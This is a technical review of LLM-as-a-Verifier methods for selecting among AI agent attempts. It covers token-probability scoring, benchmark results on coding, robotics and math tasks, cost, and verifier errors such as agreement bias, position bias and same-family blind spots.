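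### Asking the model for its probabilities

A developer without access to logprobs could ask the model to state how likely each rating is. Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, compared this with reading the token probabilities. They had GPT-4o-mini assess the titles and abstracts of 96,800 journal articles on the four-point scale that British universities use for research quality. Scores for individual articles weren't available, so they correlated the model's scores with the average score of the department that submitted each article.

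Averages weighted by the model's stated percentages correlated less well with departmental quality than ordinary ratings did. In the health and life sciences, more than half the replies gave exactly the same percentages for ratings 1 to 4 (10%, 20%, 40% and 30%). These replies put the chance of a 3 at 40%, but other requests about the same articles produced a 3 more than 90% of the time.

The token probabilities came much closer to how often the model gave each rating. Averages weighted by these probabilities had the highest correlation in 24 of the 34 subject areas, which contained 98% of the articles, but overall they improved only slightly on a standard prompt. The standard prompt let the model discuss the article before rating it, while the token-probability prompt asked for an immediate rating.

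This supports treating token probabilities as a good description of the model's own behavior, but it does not show that the model is right. If a model would give a flawed article a 3 in 99 out of 100 runs, a 99% probability for that score accurately predicts the model's rating but is poor evidence of the article's quality.

Token probabilities vary a little between identical requests. For one article, five requests with the same prompt gave probabilities between 82% and 92% for a rating of 3, and expected scores between 3.08 and 3.18. A difference of a few hundredths between two candidates' expected scores may therefore be noise, even though it breaks a tie.

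### Format, symbols and the 20-token cap

Qi and colleagues link the saturation they observed to JSON output. But their prompt also makes the verdict follow from a fixed rule, which could produce near-certainty in any format. Once the judge has marked a claim as fabricated, the rule requires it to answer "No". LLM-as-a-Verifier leaves more open at the score position, because the analysis doesn't determine whether a trajectory deserves a D or an E.

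The order of the symbols can matter as much as the wording of the question. Zawistowski tested a version of Mistral 7B with the five options in different orders. For relevance, the expected score's correlation with human ratings was 0.44 in ascending order, 0.42 in reverse order and 0.20 in random order. Letters used as scores may also have other meanings in the prompt. In LLM-as-a-Verifier, A and B label the two trajectories and are also the two highest grades, so some of a letter's probability could come from the label instead of the assessment.

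The system also has to count the right tokens. In Gemma 3's vocabulary, a rule that accepts every token beginning with "no" matches 765 tokens, including " not" and " November". *Auditing the Judge* compared such a rule with exact matching and found that AUROC changed by at most 0.0011, presumably because the irrelevant tokens had almost no probability at that position.

Limiting the list to the 20 most likely tokens had even less effect, changing AUROC by at most 0.00009 in the same study. That result is for yes-or-no verdicts, but a 20-letter scale should also lose little.

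The cap does matter if the developer flattens the distribution. A letter with a logprob of −15 has a probability of about 0.00003% and has almost no effect on an ordinary expected score. At a temperature of 10, its weight would be *e*^−1.5, or 0.22, compared with nearly 1 for the most likely letter. Omitting such letters can then change the score substantially, so a high temperature is safe only if the list includes every letter on the scale.

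Numerical rounding also limits how finely token probabilities can separate candidates. Thelwall and Yang print the logprobs for one rating as −0.003 for "3", −5.753 for "2" and −9.878 for "4", which give an expected score of 2.997. The gaps between these values are 5.750 and 4.125, both multiples of 0.125, and so are the gaps at the other positions in their example. This suggests that the model's logits were rounded to steps of that size. One step changes the odds between two ratings by about 13%, so candidates that differ by less may get the same probabilities, and flattening the distribution cannot then separate them.

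### Which models return logprobs

Many of the strongest models don't provide logprobs. Qi and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, Anthropic's API didn't return them for any Claude model. OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying, didn't return them while reasoning was on, so developers could get them from GPT-5.4 only by setting its reasoning effort to "none". They could still ask GPT-5.4 to write an analysis with reasoning off, but would lose the benefit of the reasoning mode.

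Kwok and colleagues' main verifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, returns logprobs, but newer Gemini models reportedly don't. A team that builds its verifier on 2.5 Flash therefore depends on an older model and on Google continuing to offer it. The two-stage workaround also depends on both.

Open-weight models, which developers can download and run themselves, avoid this problem. They provide the probability of every token in the vocabulary, with no 20-token cap, and developers can also train a probe on the models' internal activations. Qi and colleagues ran their Qwen3.5 judges this way. But developers have to supply the hardware, and the best open model may be a weaker judge than the best closed one.

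If a closed model doesn't expose its token probabilities, a developer can still score the model's written analysis to decide which verdicts to check. Qi and colleagues found that, on three of Indeed's factual and relevance checks with GPT-5.4-mini, sending 18% to 23% of verdicts to a person would catch 71% to 88% of the errors. To choose between candidates, the developer can average repeated ratings instead.

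## How much better the selected solutions are

A verifier that ranks most pairs of attempts correctly may still increase the number of solved tasks only slightly, because its choice doesn't matter when all the attempts at a task pass or all fail. Kwok and colleagues measured the gain in solved tasks by running the full method with their default settings on agent benchmarks in coding and medicine. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the verifier on the coding tasks.

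### Coding and medical agents

GPT-5.5 made five attempts at each Terminal-Bench V2 task. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 each made one attempt per issue in SWE-Bench Verified.

| Benchmark | Candidates per task | Pass@1 | Selected | Oracle ceiling | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 | 5, one model | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 3, one from each model | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |

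On Terminal-Bench V2, selection raised the number of tasks solved from about 74 to 77 of 89, and a perfect selector would have solved 82. Picking at random from the same attempts would also solve 74 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.3 to 2.5 tasks, depending on whether the failed attempts are concentrated in a few tasks or spread over many. The gain of three tasks is 1.2 to 2.4 standard deviations, so luck could account for much of it.

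On SWE-Bench Verified, the gain over a random pick is about 10 of 500 issues, or between 2.0 and 2.8 standard deviations by the same calculation. Luck is a less likely explanation here, but a random pick is also a weaker baseline. A developer with access to all three models could use the best one, Claude Opus 4.5, which resolves 76.8% of the issues alone. Selection beat it by 1.4 points, or seven issues, but required attempts from two more models as well as the verifier. Selection closed 18% of the gap when the gap is measured from Opus 4.5 instead of the average of the three models.

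The third benchmark, MedAgentBench, has agents look up patient information and follow clinical guidelines in a simulated health record system. Claude Opus 4.8 made five attempts at each task, and selecting among them raised its success rate from 70.2% to 73.3%.

Selection by point ratings has closed a larger share of the gap on other pools of attempts. Suvarna and colleagues collected 32 attempts per task from Qwen3.5-9B on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a later version of the same benchmark. Pass@1 was 21.6% and the ceiling was 56.2%. Selecting by GLM-5.2's written scores raised the success rate to 44.0%, which closed 65% of the gap. When Qwen3.5-9B judged its own attempts, selection closed 41%. These results don't show that point ratings select better than expected scores, because a weak agent with 32 attempts leaves far more room for improvement than a strong agent with five, and GLM-5.2 may also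 be a better judge than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

On the three agent benchmarks, Kwok and colleagues compare their whole system, including its pairwise prompts, criteria and repeats, with no selection. They don't report results on any of these benchmarks for the same verifier using point ratings on the same pool and breaking ties at random, a comparison that would show how much the score distribution adds.

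### Leaderboard comparisons and records

Kwok and colleagues also compare their Terminal-Bench V2 result with the benchmark's leaderboard, where the best entry they cite reached 84.7% with GPT-5.5. Their system scored 1.8 points higher, a difference of fewer than two tasks. The leaderboard scores are also from single attempts, whereas their system made five attempts and chose one.

A leaderboard score also depends on the harness, the software that runs a model as an agent. On Terminal-Bench's version 2.1 leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in OpenAI's Codex CLI and 78.2% in the Terminus 2 harness, with published margins of error of about two points either way. This 5.2-point difference is larger than the 3.4 points that selection added on V2, and changing the harness requires no extra attempts.

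To show that their gains don't depend on one harness, Kwok and colleagues repeated the V2 test in two others:

| Harness and source of candidates | Gemini 3.1 Pro, one attempt | Claude Opus 4.6, one attempt | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminus-Kira, Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.8% | 74.7% | 79.4% |
| Terminus-2, GPT-5.3-Codex | 68.5% | 62.9% | 71.2% |

In Terminus-Kira, Opus 4.6 produced the candidates, so its single-attempt score is a reasonable baseline, although it comes from the official results rather than the same five attempts. The gain over that baseline is 4.7 points. In Terminus-2, GPT-5.3-Codex produced the candidates, but the comparison includes only the other two models. The reported gains of 8.3 and 2.7 points therefore combine the effect of selection with the difference between GPT-5.3-Codex and those models. Without GPT-5.3-Codex's Pass@1, we can't tell whether selection contributed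 to these gains or by how much.

Kwok and colleagues first claimed a record for the method in a post on April 9, 2026. They sampled five attempts per task from Claude Opus 4.6 in a harness called ForgeCode, and selection raised the success rate from 81.8% to 86.4%. The July paper claims a record of 86.5% with GPT-5.5 and a different harness. Both records correspond to about 77 of 89 tasks. The GPT-5.5 agent had a higher success rate before selection (Pass@1), but selection added about three tasks instead of four, so the final results were nearly the same.

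Both claims concern an outdated version of the benchmark. Suvarna and colleagues cite a best leaderboard result of 87.4% on version 2.1, but the two versions' scores are not directly comparable. Terminal-Bench then released version 3.0, followed by version 4.0 by August 2026. The developers removed eight tasks and fixed 19 for version 4.0, and Terminal-Bench requires new runs for results on it. Two of the eight tasks had become too easy, since every model in the latest generation solved them in all five attempts. Selection cannot improve results on such tasks, so a harder benchmark may leave more room for selection to help.

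More seriously, OpenAI has concluded that SWE-Bench Verified has lost its value as a measure of coding ability, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. In an audit released on February 23, 2026, OpenAI examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 issues, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of those had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

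The faulty tests affect at least 82 issues, or 16% of the benchmark. On those issues, the tests may reject a correct solution that the verifier picks or accept an incorrect one. This makes the seven-issue lead over Opus 4.5 hard to interpret. The 84.4% ceiling is also uncertain, because the pool may have contained correct solutions to some of the issues that no candidate was counted as solving.

### Robot videos and the counting of ties

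The largest reported advantage over point ratings comes from robotics. RoboRewardBench tests models that judge videos of robots handling objects. Kwok and colleagues took 500 pairs of videos in which robots followed the same instruction but made different amounts of progress. The verifier, Qwen 3.6 35B, had to pick the video showing more progress. The test measures pairwise accuracy, so it has no Pass@1 or oracle ceiling.

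| Method | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expected score, 8 repeats | 87.4% |
| Expected score, 1 repeat | 81.5% |
| RoboReward-8B, trained on about 45,000 robot episodes | 81.4% |
| Robometer-4B, trained on about 1 million comparisons | 78.8% |
| TOPReward, probability of "True" | 74.7% |
| Point rating from Qwen 3.6 35B | 70.8% |

Kwok and colleagues don't state how they counted ties on this benchmark. If they counted ties as errors, as they did in their Terminal-Bench experiments, some of the 16.6-point difference between 70.8% and 87.4% comes from ties, which a coin flip would break correctly half the time. If 21.4% of pairs tied, counting each tie as half correct would raise the point rating's accuracy to 81.5%, the same as one reading of the expected score. The discrete judge tied more often than that on Terminal-Bench V2 when it judged each pair once.

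Ties can't account for the whole difference at eight repeats. Even if every pair that the point rating got "wrong" was a tie, half credit would raise its accuracy only to 85.4%. It is unclear whether the 70.8% comes from one rating or an average of eight. If it is an average, averaging would have removed many of the ties, so the correction would be smaller and more of the advantage would be real. The robot results are therefore the strongest sign in the paper that the distribution can help with selection, but the advantage at eight repeats could be anywhere from two points to more than ten.

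The lead over the trained models depends on repetition. With one reading, the expected score was level with RoboReward-8B, and the six-point lead appeared only after eight. RoboReward-8B may also score lower because of ties, since Kwok and colleagues describe its ordinary output as discrete scores. They also compared the same model's ratings with human ones. Reading its probabilities and averaging eight runs reduced the mean absolute error, the average distance from the human rating, from 1.11 to 0.72. This experiment changed both the scoring method and the number of runs, and the error can fall without any improvement in ranking. If the human ratings of two videos are 2 and 4, a model that gives them 2.5 and 3.5 has half the error of one that gives them 1 and 5, but both models prefer the same video.

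### Choosing among 20 attempts

With a larger pool, the verifier has more to choose from and the tournament's schedule matters more. Kwok and colleagues collected 20 attempts at each Terminal-Bench V2 task in the Terminus-2 harness and compared their pivot tournament with V1, an earlier method by Singh and colleagues. In V1, a model produces several solutions in parallel, then checks them by comparing pairs. V1's budget is a multiple of the number of candidates, N, so a budget of 3N allows 60 comparisons for 20 candidates.

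| Method | Comparisons in total | Success rate | Tasks solved, of 89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick (Pass@1) | none | 52.64% | 46.8 |
| V1, budget N | 1,400 | 64.64% | 57.5 |
| V1, budget 3N | 4,200 | 65.62% | 58.4 |
| V1, budget 7N | 9,800 | 65.53% | 58.3 |
| Pivot tournament, 1 pivot | 2,570 | 65.83% | 58.6 |
| Pivot tournament, 3 pivots | 4,723 | 66.17% | 58.9 |
| Pivot tournament, 9 pivots | 9,630 | 67.13% | 59.7 |
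| Full round robin | 13,111 | 67.42% | 60.0 |

The last column converts the success rates into tasks. Fractions can arise when a figure is an average over several runs.

Selection made a much larger difference here than with five attempts by GPT-5.5, because this agent passed only about half the time and often had both good and bad attempts at the same task. Selection solved between 11 and 13 more tasks than a random pick. V1 achieved most of that gain with 1,400 comparisons, solving about 10.7 more tasks. The full round robin used more than nine times as many comparisons and solved only another 2.5.

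The pivot tournament's advantage over V1 is smaller still. It solved half a task more than V1 at 3N when using three pivots and slightly more comparisons, and 1.4 more than V1 at 7N when using nine pivots and slightly fewer comparisons. V1 stopped improving after 5N, where it reached 65.85%, while the tournament improved with every increase in pivots, which supports the tournament's design. The results don't show whether the schedule or the score produced the difference. Kwok and colleagues group V1 with judges that reduce the distribution to one discrete score, and if they ran it that way, the two methods differed in both schedule and score.

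The number of comparisons also allows a rough estimate of the ceiling. The totals fit about 69 tasks with a real choice to make, each of which must have had at least one correct attempt. The ceiling would then be at least 77.5%, and the full round robin would have closed at most 59% of the gap. If the agent had also solved all the other tasks, the ceiling would be 100% and the round robin would have closed 31% of the gap.

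### Single steps and math problems

A verifier can also choose between actions while the agent is working. At each step, the agent proposes several actions, the verifier scores them, and the system carries out only the highest-scoring one. Kwok and colleagues tested this on Terminal-Bench and on TauBench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks.

| Benchmark and agent | 1 action per step | 3 actions | 9 actions |
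|---|---|---|---|
| TauBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.7% | 54.0% | 55.7% |
| Terminal-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash | 49.8% | 51.4% | 54.3% |

Three proposals per step gave most of the benefit of nine on TauBench and about a third of it on Terminal-Bench. Choosing among proposals at each step can prevent a harmful command from running, which choosing among finished attempts cannot do. Its results have no simple oracle ceiling, because each chosen action affects what the agent proposes next.

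The same paper reports results for SWE-Bench Lite, a smaller set of software issues, and for two math competitions, AIME and HMMT. This time it includes point ratings. N is again the number of candidates, and the budgets are those Kwok and colleagues report.

| Method | Verification budget | SWE-Bench Lite | AIME | HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | none | 23.5% | 71.5% | 52.0% |
| Point rating of each candidate | N | 29.7% | 83.3% | 63.5% |
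| V1 | 3N | 31.0% | 86.0% | 73.3% |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier | 2N | 33.0% | 90.0% | 73.3% |

Point ratings achieved between 54% and 65% of LLM-as-a-Verifier's total gain with half its verification budget. The rest of the gain may not come from reading the distribution alone, because the full method also compares candidates in pairs and uses more calls. V1, which also compares pairs, matched LLM-as-a-Verifier on HMMT and scored four points lower on AIME. Those four points are little more than one problem if the AIME test used a single year's 30 problems.

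The comparison leaves out majority vote, the usual low-compute method for math problems, which selects the final answer that most candidates give. Liang and Kawaguchi (2026), in *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning*, compared majority vote with a verifier on solutions from open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. With 48 candidates, majority vote was right on 82.4% of problems from the MATH benchmark and 64.6% from AIME 2025. Choosing the solution the verifier scored highest gave 81.0% and 64.2%. LLM-as-a-Verifier might have done better than the verifier they used, but a method proposed for math should at least be able to beat majority vote.

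Majority vote helps little on most agent tasks because two correct programs or working database repairs can differ in almost every line, while correct solutions to a math problem end in the same number. The case for a verifier is therefore stronger for the long agent tasks that Kwok and colleagues emphasize than for competition math.

### Tests by other researchers

Tomihari and Ichikawa ran LLM-as-a-Verifier as a baseline for their own method. They used two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, on eight benchmarks in coding, science, general knowledge and math. Each model generated and judged its own candidates, five for each coding problem and three for each of the others. The verifier used three criteria, four repeats and two pivots. For comparison without selection, they used the first candidate in each pool.

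| Benchmark | Gemma, first | Gemma, selected | Qwen, first | Qwen, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 83.22% | 87.58% | 78.10% | 78.58% |
| HumanEval+ | 95.12% | 95.73% | 82.93% | 84.76% |
| MBPP | 82.01% | 81.75% | 75.40% | 76.46% |
| MMLU-Pro | 85.70% | 85.65% | 75.05% | 75.80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.79% | 80.30% | 52.53% | 53.03% |
| AIME 2025 | 73.33% | 76.67% | 23.33% | 23.33% |
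| AMC 2023 | 97.50% | 97.50% | 70.00% | 75.00% |
| MATH-500 | 98.60% | 98.40% | 87.00% | 89.20% |

Selection beat the first candidate in 11 of the 16 settings, tied in two and lost in three. The average gain was 1.3 points. All three losses were smaller than 0.3 points, but several of the wins were also tiny. Gemma's gain of more than three points on AIME, for example, amounts to one more problem solved out of 30.

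The results on LiveCodeBench are more informative because it is larger, with 1,055 programming problems, and because Tomihari and Ichikawa report the ceiling, which is the number of problems a perfect selector would have solved. Gemma's first candidates solved 878 problems, the selected ones solved 924, and the ceiling was 938, so selection closed 77% of the gap between the first candidates and the ceiling. For Qwen, the figures were 824, 829 and 840, so selection closed 31% of a much smaller gap.

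Tomihari and Ichikawa disabled the models' thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before it answers. This probably weakened both the candidates and the judgements, so the results may understate what current models can do with thinking on. The solutions to their tasks were also much shorter than agent trajectories. Still, when these independent researchers used the method without choosing the strongest available agent, the usual gain was modest.

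Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, tested selection on longer tasks, using 445 Terminal-Bench 2.1 trajectories that the LLM-as-a-Verifier developers had released, five for each of 89 tasks. Every attempt passed on 50 tasks and none passed on three, so only the other 36 required a choice. Their own system sends agents to run checks on the files each attempt left behind.

| Selector and verifier model | All 89 tasks | 36 tasks with a choice |
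|---|---|---|
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, written scores, GPT-5.6 Luna | 74 | 24 |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, logprobs, DeepSeek V4 Flash | about 78 | about 28 |
| Agent-as-a-Verifier, GPT-5.6 Luna | 80 | 30 |
| Oracle ceiling | 86 | 36 |

In the first two rows, the result with logprobs is four tasks higher than the one without. The rows also use different verifier models, so the difference may come from the models, the logprobs or both. Sun and colleagues took the second result from the developers' release instead of running it themselves.

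The scoring rule also favors Agent-as-a-Verifier. It counts a task as a success if any of the attempts tied for first place passes, and a system that sorts attempts into a few verdicts will produce more ties than one that averages many scores. A developer can submit only one of the tied attempts, so Agent-as-a-Verifier's real success rate could be lower than 80 of 89.

Sun and colleagues attribute LLM-as-a-Verifier's weaker result to scores that are too close together. Of the 180 scores for the 36 contested tasks, 139 fell between 0.45 and 0.55, and the median gap between the top two candidates was 0.049. These numbers look like tournament averages, which the preference formula limits to between about 0.27 and 0.73. If so, a gap of 0.049 corresponds to an average advantage of nearly four levels on the 20-level scale. The narrow range would then come mainly from the formula, and inaccurate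 scoring would explain the verifier's wrong choices better than the closeness of the scores.

### When no candidate is correct

Even a perfect selector fails when every candidate is wrong. Tomihari and Ichikawa try to improve the pool of candidates by using what the verifier found. If the best candidate's score is low or the verifier leaves several criteria unresolved, their system generates three more solutions by repairing the top candidate, repairing the runner-up and trying a new approach. For coding problems, the system discards any new solution that doesn't compile, fails a public test or duplicates an existing one. The verifier then chooses among the remaining new solutions and the original top candidate.

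This procedure solved 18 of the 117 LiveCodeBench problems on which all five of Gemma's initial candidates were wrong, and seven of the 215 such problems for Qwen. Selecting among the initial candidates would have solved none of them. Some of the improvement may come from the extra attempts rather than the verifier's feedback, because the experiment didn't include a system that generated three more candidates without feedback.

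Repair also introduced errors. With Gemma, it got four fewer problems right than plain selection among those that had a correct candidate from the start. Its final total was 938, compared with 924 for plain selection. This equals the ceiling of the original pool only because the 18 repairs offset 18 failures on problems that already had a correct candidate. Across all 16 settings, repair beat plain selection in nine, tied in four and lost in three.

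### Running time and cost

On LiveCodeBench, selection took about four times as long as writing the candidates. Gemma took an average of 40 seconds per problem to generate five solutions and 156 seconds to choose one, while Qwen took 36 and 169 seconds. Selection requires about 100 judgements per problem with five candidates, two pivots, three criteria and four repeats, but only 36 with three candidates. On AIME, selection took about as long as generation.

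The repair method was faster than plain selection in all eight settings that Tomihari and Ichikawa timed, even though it sometimes wrote new solutions. On LiveCodeBench it took 109 seconds with Gemma and 69 with Qwen. Tomihari and Ichikawa warn that batching and caching differed between runs, so the times are a rough guide to how long each method takes and don't establish which is more efficient.

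The trade-off is different for agents that work in a terminal, because they spend much of their time waiting for commands to finish. Sun and colleagues estimate that generating one trajectory takes about three minutes and costs about two cents. In their setup, LLM-as-a-Verifier made about five comparisons per task, each taking a few seconds, while Agent-as-a-Verifier took tens of minutes to check each trajectory. Agent-as-a-Verifier therefore needed far more time to gain its six extra tasks over the version with written scores.

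Running the extra attempts may cost more than running the verifier. In the main Terminal-Bench V2 experiment, making five attempts at each of 89 tasks instead of one required 356 extra agent runs. Selection solved three more tasks, or about 119 extra runs per additional task solved. On the pool of 20 attempts with a Pass@1 of 52.64%, selection by full round robin solved 13 more tasks with 1,691 extra runs, or about 129 per additional task.

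A developer can save compute by generating more candidates only when they are likely to help. Liang and Kawaguchi trained a small controller that starts with four solutions to a math problem and chooses whether to accept the one the verifier rated highest, take a majority vote or generate more. It reached 82.4% on MATH and 62.8% on AIME 2025 with 55% of the compute needed to choose among 48 solutions every time. Training the controller required problems with known answers, so a developer who wanted one for agent tasks would first need a set of tasks with reliable tests.

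## Errors that finer scores do not remove

Generating more candidates helps only if the verifier can tell a correct attempt from one that merely looks correct. Some researchers think selection fails mostly because verifiers can't do this reliably. A verifier that only reads a trajectory hasn't run the program or checked the database. If it judges the same attempt eight times, all eight judgements share the same model's blind spots. On this view, verifiers lack evidence and independence, which a finer score does not provide.

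### What averaging leaves behind

Suppose a verifier compares pairs of attempts, one correct and one incorrect, on the 20-letter scale. The gap between the two scores varies from run to run with a standard deviation of three letters. On 80% of the pairs, the correct attempt is one letter ahead on average. On the other 20%, the incorrect attempt has a fault that the verifier overlooks every time, and the incorrect attempt is one letter ahead instead. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, the correct attempt scores higher this often:

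| Runs averaged | Ordinary pairs | Pairs with an overlooked fault | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 37% | 58% |
| 8 | 83% | 17% | 70% |
| 24 | 95% | 5% | 77% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 80% |

Averaging runs raises the verifier's overall accuracy, but never above 80%, and it makes the verifier more consistently wrong on the pairs with the overlooked fault. Reading the score distribution has the same limit because it works like adding runs. Raising the limit requires changing the verifier's input, changing how it examines the work, or adding a judge that makes different mistakes.

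### Agreement bias

*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) measures one such error in models that read both text and images. The paper calls it agreement bias, a tendency to approve flawed work. The researchers collected about 1,300 trajectories from two benchmarks. VisualWebArena has 910 tasks on simulated websites, such as adding the least expensive opaque phone case to a shopping cart, and OSWorld has 369 tasks in desktop programs. The agents succeeded on 47% of the VisualWebArena tasks and 22% of the OSWorld tasks. Each verifier saw the full sequence of screenshots and actions and answered "success", "partial success" or "failure", with partial success counted as failure. The researchers compared these verdicts with the results of the benchmarks' checking scripts, after fixing faults in the VisualWebArena scripts.

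Gemini 2.5 Flash, the main verifier in LLM-as-a-Verifier, recognized 94% of the successful attempts but only 55% of the failures. Four of the 14 models in the paper's results detected between 34% and 44% of failures, although the paper describes failure detection as falling "as low as 50%". GPT-5 did best, at 78%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may miss fewer failures.

An agent told to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind added one to the cart without comparing prices and never checked out. Verifiers that reasoned before answering approved the attempt and wrote justifications for it. Failures were hardest to detect when the agent stopped early. In OSWorld, three verifiers caught an average of 89% of the failures in attempts longer than 30 steps, but only 41% in attempts of up to 10 steps. An agent that runs for a long time has often gone visibly wrong, for example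 by opening one irrelevant program after another.

The bias also increased when the agent was stronger than the verifier. Gemini 2.0 Flash detected 42% of the failures of an agent built on GPT-4o, but only 28% when the agent was built on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The same bias could also affect the main Terminal-Bench experiment, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the work of the much stronger GPT-5.5. It may be weaker there, because terminal logs are text and a verifier that compares two attempts may notice faults it would miss when judging one alone.

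### Scales, votes and calibration

Andrade and colleagues tried 28 scoring templates, including verbal ratings, scores from 1 to 10, lists of true-or-false statements and scales with an "uncertain" option. They also reworded the criteria and shuffled their order. The models still chose ratings near the top and rarely chose "uncertain". A two-way verdict made this bias worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 36% of failures in VisualWebArena with two options, compared with 47% on the three-way scale. Scales finer than three levels made no meaningful difference.

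Leniency does not harm selection if it raises every score equally and the scale has room for the higher scores. But on the scale from 1 to 10, 74% of Gemini's scores fell in the top tenth of the range, although fewer than half of the attempts had succeeded. The scores had an AUROC of 0.65, so they ranked successes above failures only somewhat better than chance. Token probabilities might separate some of the attempts with the same top score, but this experiment used only the written scores.

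Majority voting over eight verdicts hardly changed failure detection, which went from 47% to 48% in VisualWebArena and from 63% to 62% in OSWorld. For failed attempts in VisualWebArena, a single sampled verdict was right only 48% of the time on average. Voting favors whichever verdict the model gives more often, and for many failures that was "success".

The researchers also tried Platt scaling, which turns scores into probabilities using an S-shaped curve fitted to labeled examples, in this case 605 trajectories. For the written scores, failure detection rose only from 37% to 40%, and AUROC stayed at 0.65. A curve that always rises can't change the order of the scores or separate two equal ones, so this kind of calibration can't improve selection by itself.

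Calibration worked better when applied to the share of eight sampled verdicts that approved an attempt. Failure detection rose to 68%, from 40% with a majority vote, but recognition of successes fell from 93% to 77%. AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.73. The ranking must have improved because of the vote share, since the calibration curve doesn't reorder attempts. An attempt with eight approvals is more likely to be correct than one with five, but a majority vote treats them alike. This is evidence for keeping the distribution even when the verifier is biased. However, the better balance between the two error rates required eight calls per attempt and hundreds of labeled trajectories.

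### Describing good work before seeing the attempt

The proposed remedy, self-grounded verification, splits the judgement into two calls. In the first, the model receives only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes how people usually do such a task. In the second, it judges the trajectory with that description in the prompt.

| Verifier | Successes recognized, before | After | Failures detected, before | After |
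|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96% | 90% | 34% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96% | 92% | 40% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 88% | 55% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 87% | 64% | 78% |
| GPT-5 with thinking | 86% | 85% | 78% | 87% |

Every verifier caught more failures but also rejected a few more successes. Some of these rejections may be reasonable. The benchmark's scripts accept an agent that buys the first search result if it happens to be the cheapest, while the stricter verifier requires a price comparison.

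Most of the benefit comes from generating the description and the verdict in separate calls. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote both in a single reply, failure detection in VisualWebArena rose only from 47% to 49%. Separate calls raised it to 67%, and a dedicated prompt for the first call raised it to 71%. With the trajectory already in its context, the model tended to write a description that matched what the agent had done.

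These results complicate the claim that verifiers mainly lack evidence. The description contains no information that the model didn't already have, and giving the verifier a web search tool instead lowered failure detection slightly, to 44%. At least some of the errors came from how the model used the evidence it had.

The remedy also works with finer scores. On the scale from 1 to 10, it reduced the share of scores in the top tenth from 74% to 55% and raised AUROC from 0.65 to 0.74. A system could read the score distribution in the second call. The description depends only on the task and its starting point, so all the candidates could share it, which would add about one call per task.

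Andrade and colleagues tested a two-step verifier by giving its feedback to an agent whenever the agent tried to stop. The agent completed 54% of VisualWebArena tasks with this verifier, 46% with a verifier that judged in one step, and 45% with no verifier. They did not report how well the two-step verifier selects among finished candidates.

### Position bias

A verifier given two attempts in one prompt may favor the first or the second regardless of their quality. Every repeat with the same order shares this error, so averaging the repeats doesn't remove it.

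Scoring the attempts in both orders and averaging the gaps can remove a bias toward the first position. Suppose the correct attempt should score *d* letters higher than the other, and the first position adds *b* letters to any score. The gap is *d* + *b* when the correct attempt comes first and *d* − *b* when it comes second, so the average is *d*.

The cancellation is exact only if the first position adds the same amount in both orders. It may add less when scores are near the top of the scale. Suppose the correct attempt deserves 19 and the incorrect one 17, and the first position adds three letters but no score can exceed 20. The correct and incorrect attempts score 20 and 17 when the correct one is first, and 19 and 20 when it is second, so the average gap is one letter instead of two. The correct attempt is still ahead, but random variation can more easily reverse the result. Agreement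 bias makes this more likely because it pushes scores towards the top.

The pivot tournament in LLM-as-a-Verifier balances positions only in its first round. A candidate that then meets three pivots, and is shown first each time, has an uncompensated advantage in three of its five comparisons. If being shown first adds two letters to a candidate's margin, this candidate's average margin is 1.2 letters too high. A developer who repeats each judgement eight times could use each order four times, which would balance every pair without extra calls. Scoring each attempt alone avoids position bias but loses the benefits of comparison.

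### Verifiers from the same family

Swapping positions does not help when the verifier overlooks a fault in both orders, but a different model might notice it. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 open models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks covering math, logic puzzles, common sense and factual knowledge. All the models solved problems, and most also verified one another's answers. Each verifier wrote out its reasoning and then judged the answer "correct" or "incorrect".

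They define verifier gain as the verifier's precision minus the solver's accuracy, where precision is the share of approved answers that are correct:

precision = (*A* × *T*) / (*A* × *T* + (1 − *A*) × *F*)

*A* is the solver's accuracy, *T* is the share of correct answers that the verifier approves, and *F* is the share of incorrect answers that it approves. The gain is the improvement in accuracy that a system would approach if it kept generating answers until the verifier approved one. If the solver is 50% accurate and the verifier has Gemini 2.5 Flash's original rates from the table above (*T* = 0.94, *F* = 0.45), precision is 67.6%, a gain of 17.6 points. With the rates after self-grounded verification (0.88 and 0.24), the gain is 28.6 points. Rejecting a few more correct answers does little harm if the system can try again, whereas approving a wrong answer makes the system stop and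 return it.

Lu and colleagues found that gains were smallest when models judged their own answers, slightly larger when they judged answers from other models in their family, and largest when they judged answers from other families. Better solvers were more likely to approve wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family, and slightly less likely to approve wrong answers from other families. Verifiers also approved more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own.

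The strong reasoning models Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 gained almost nothing from checking their own solutions. One possible reason is that they already check their work while solving, which leaves fewer errors for a further check by the same model to find. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek-R1's, but in 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

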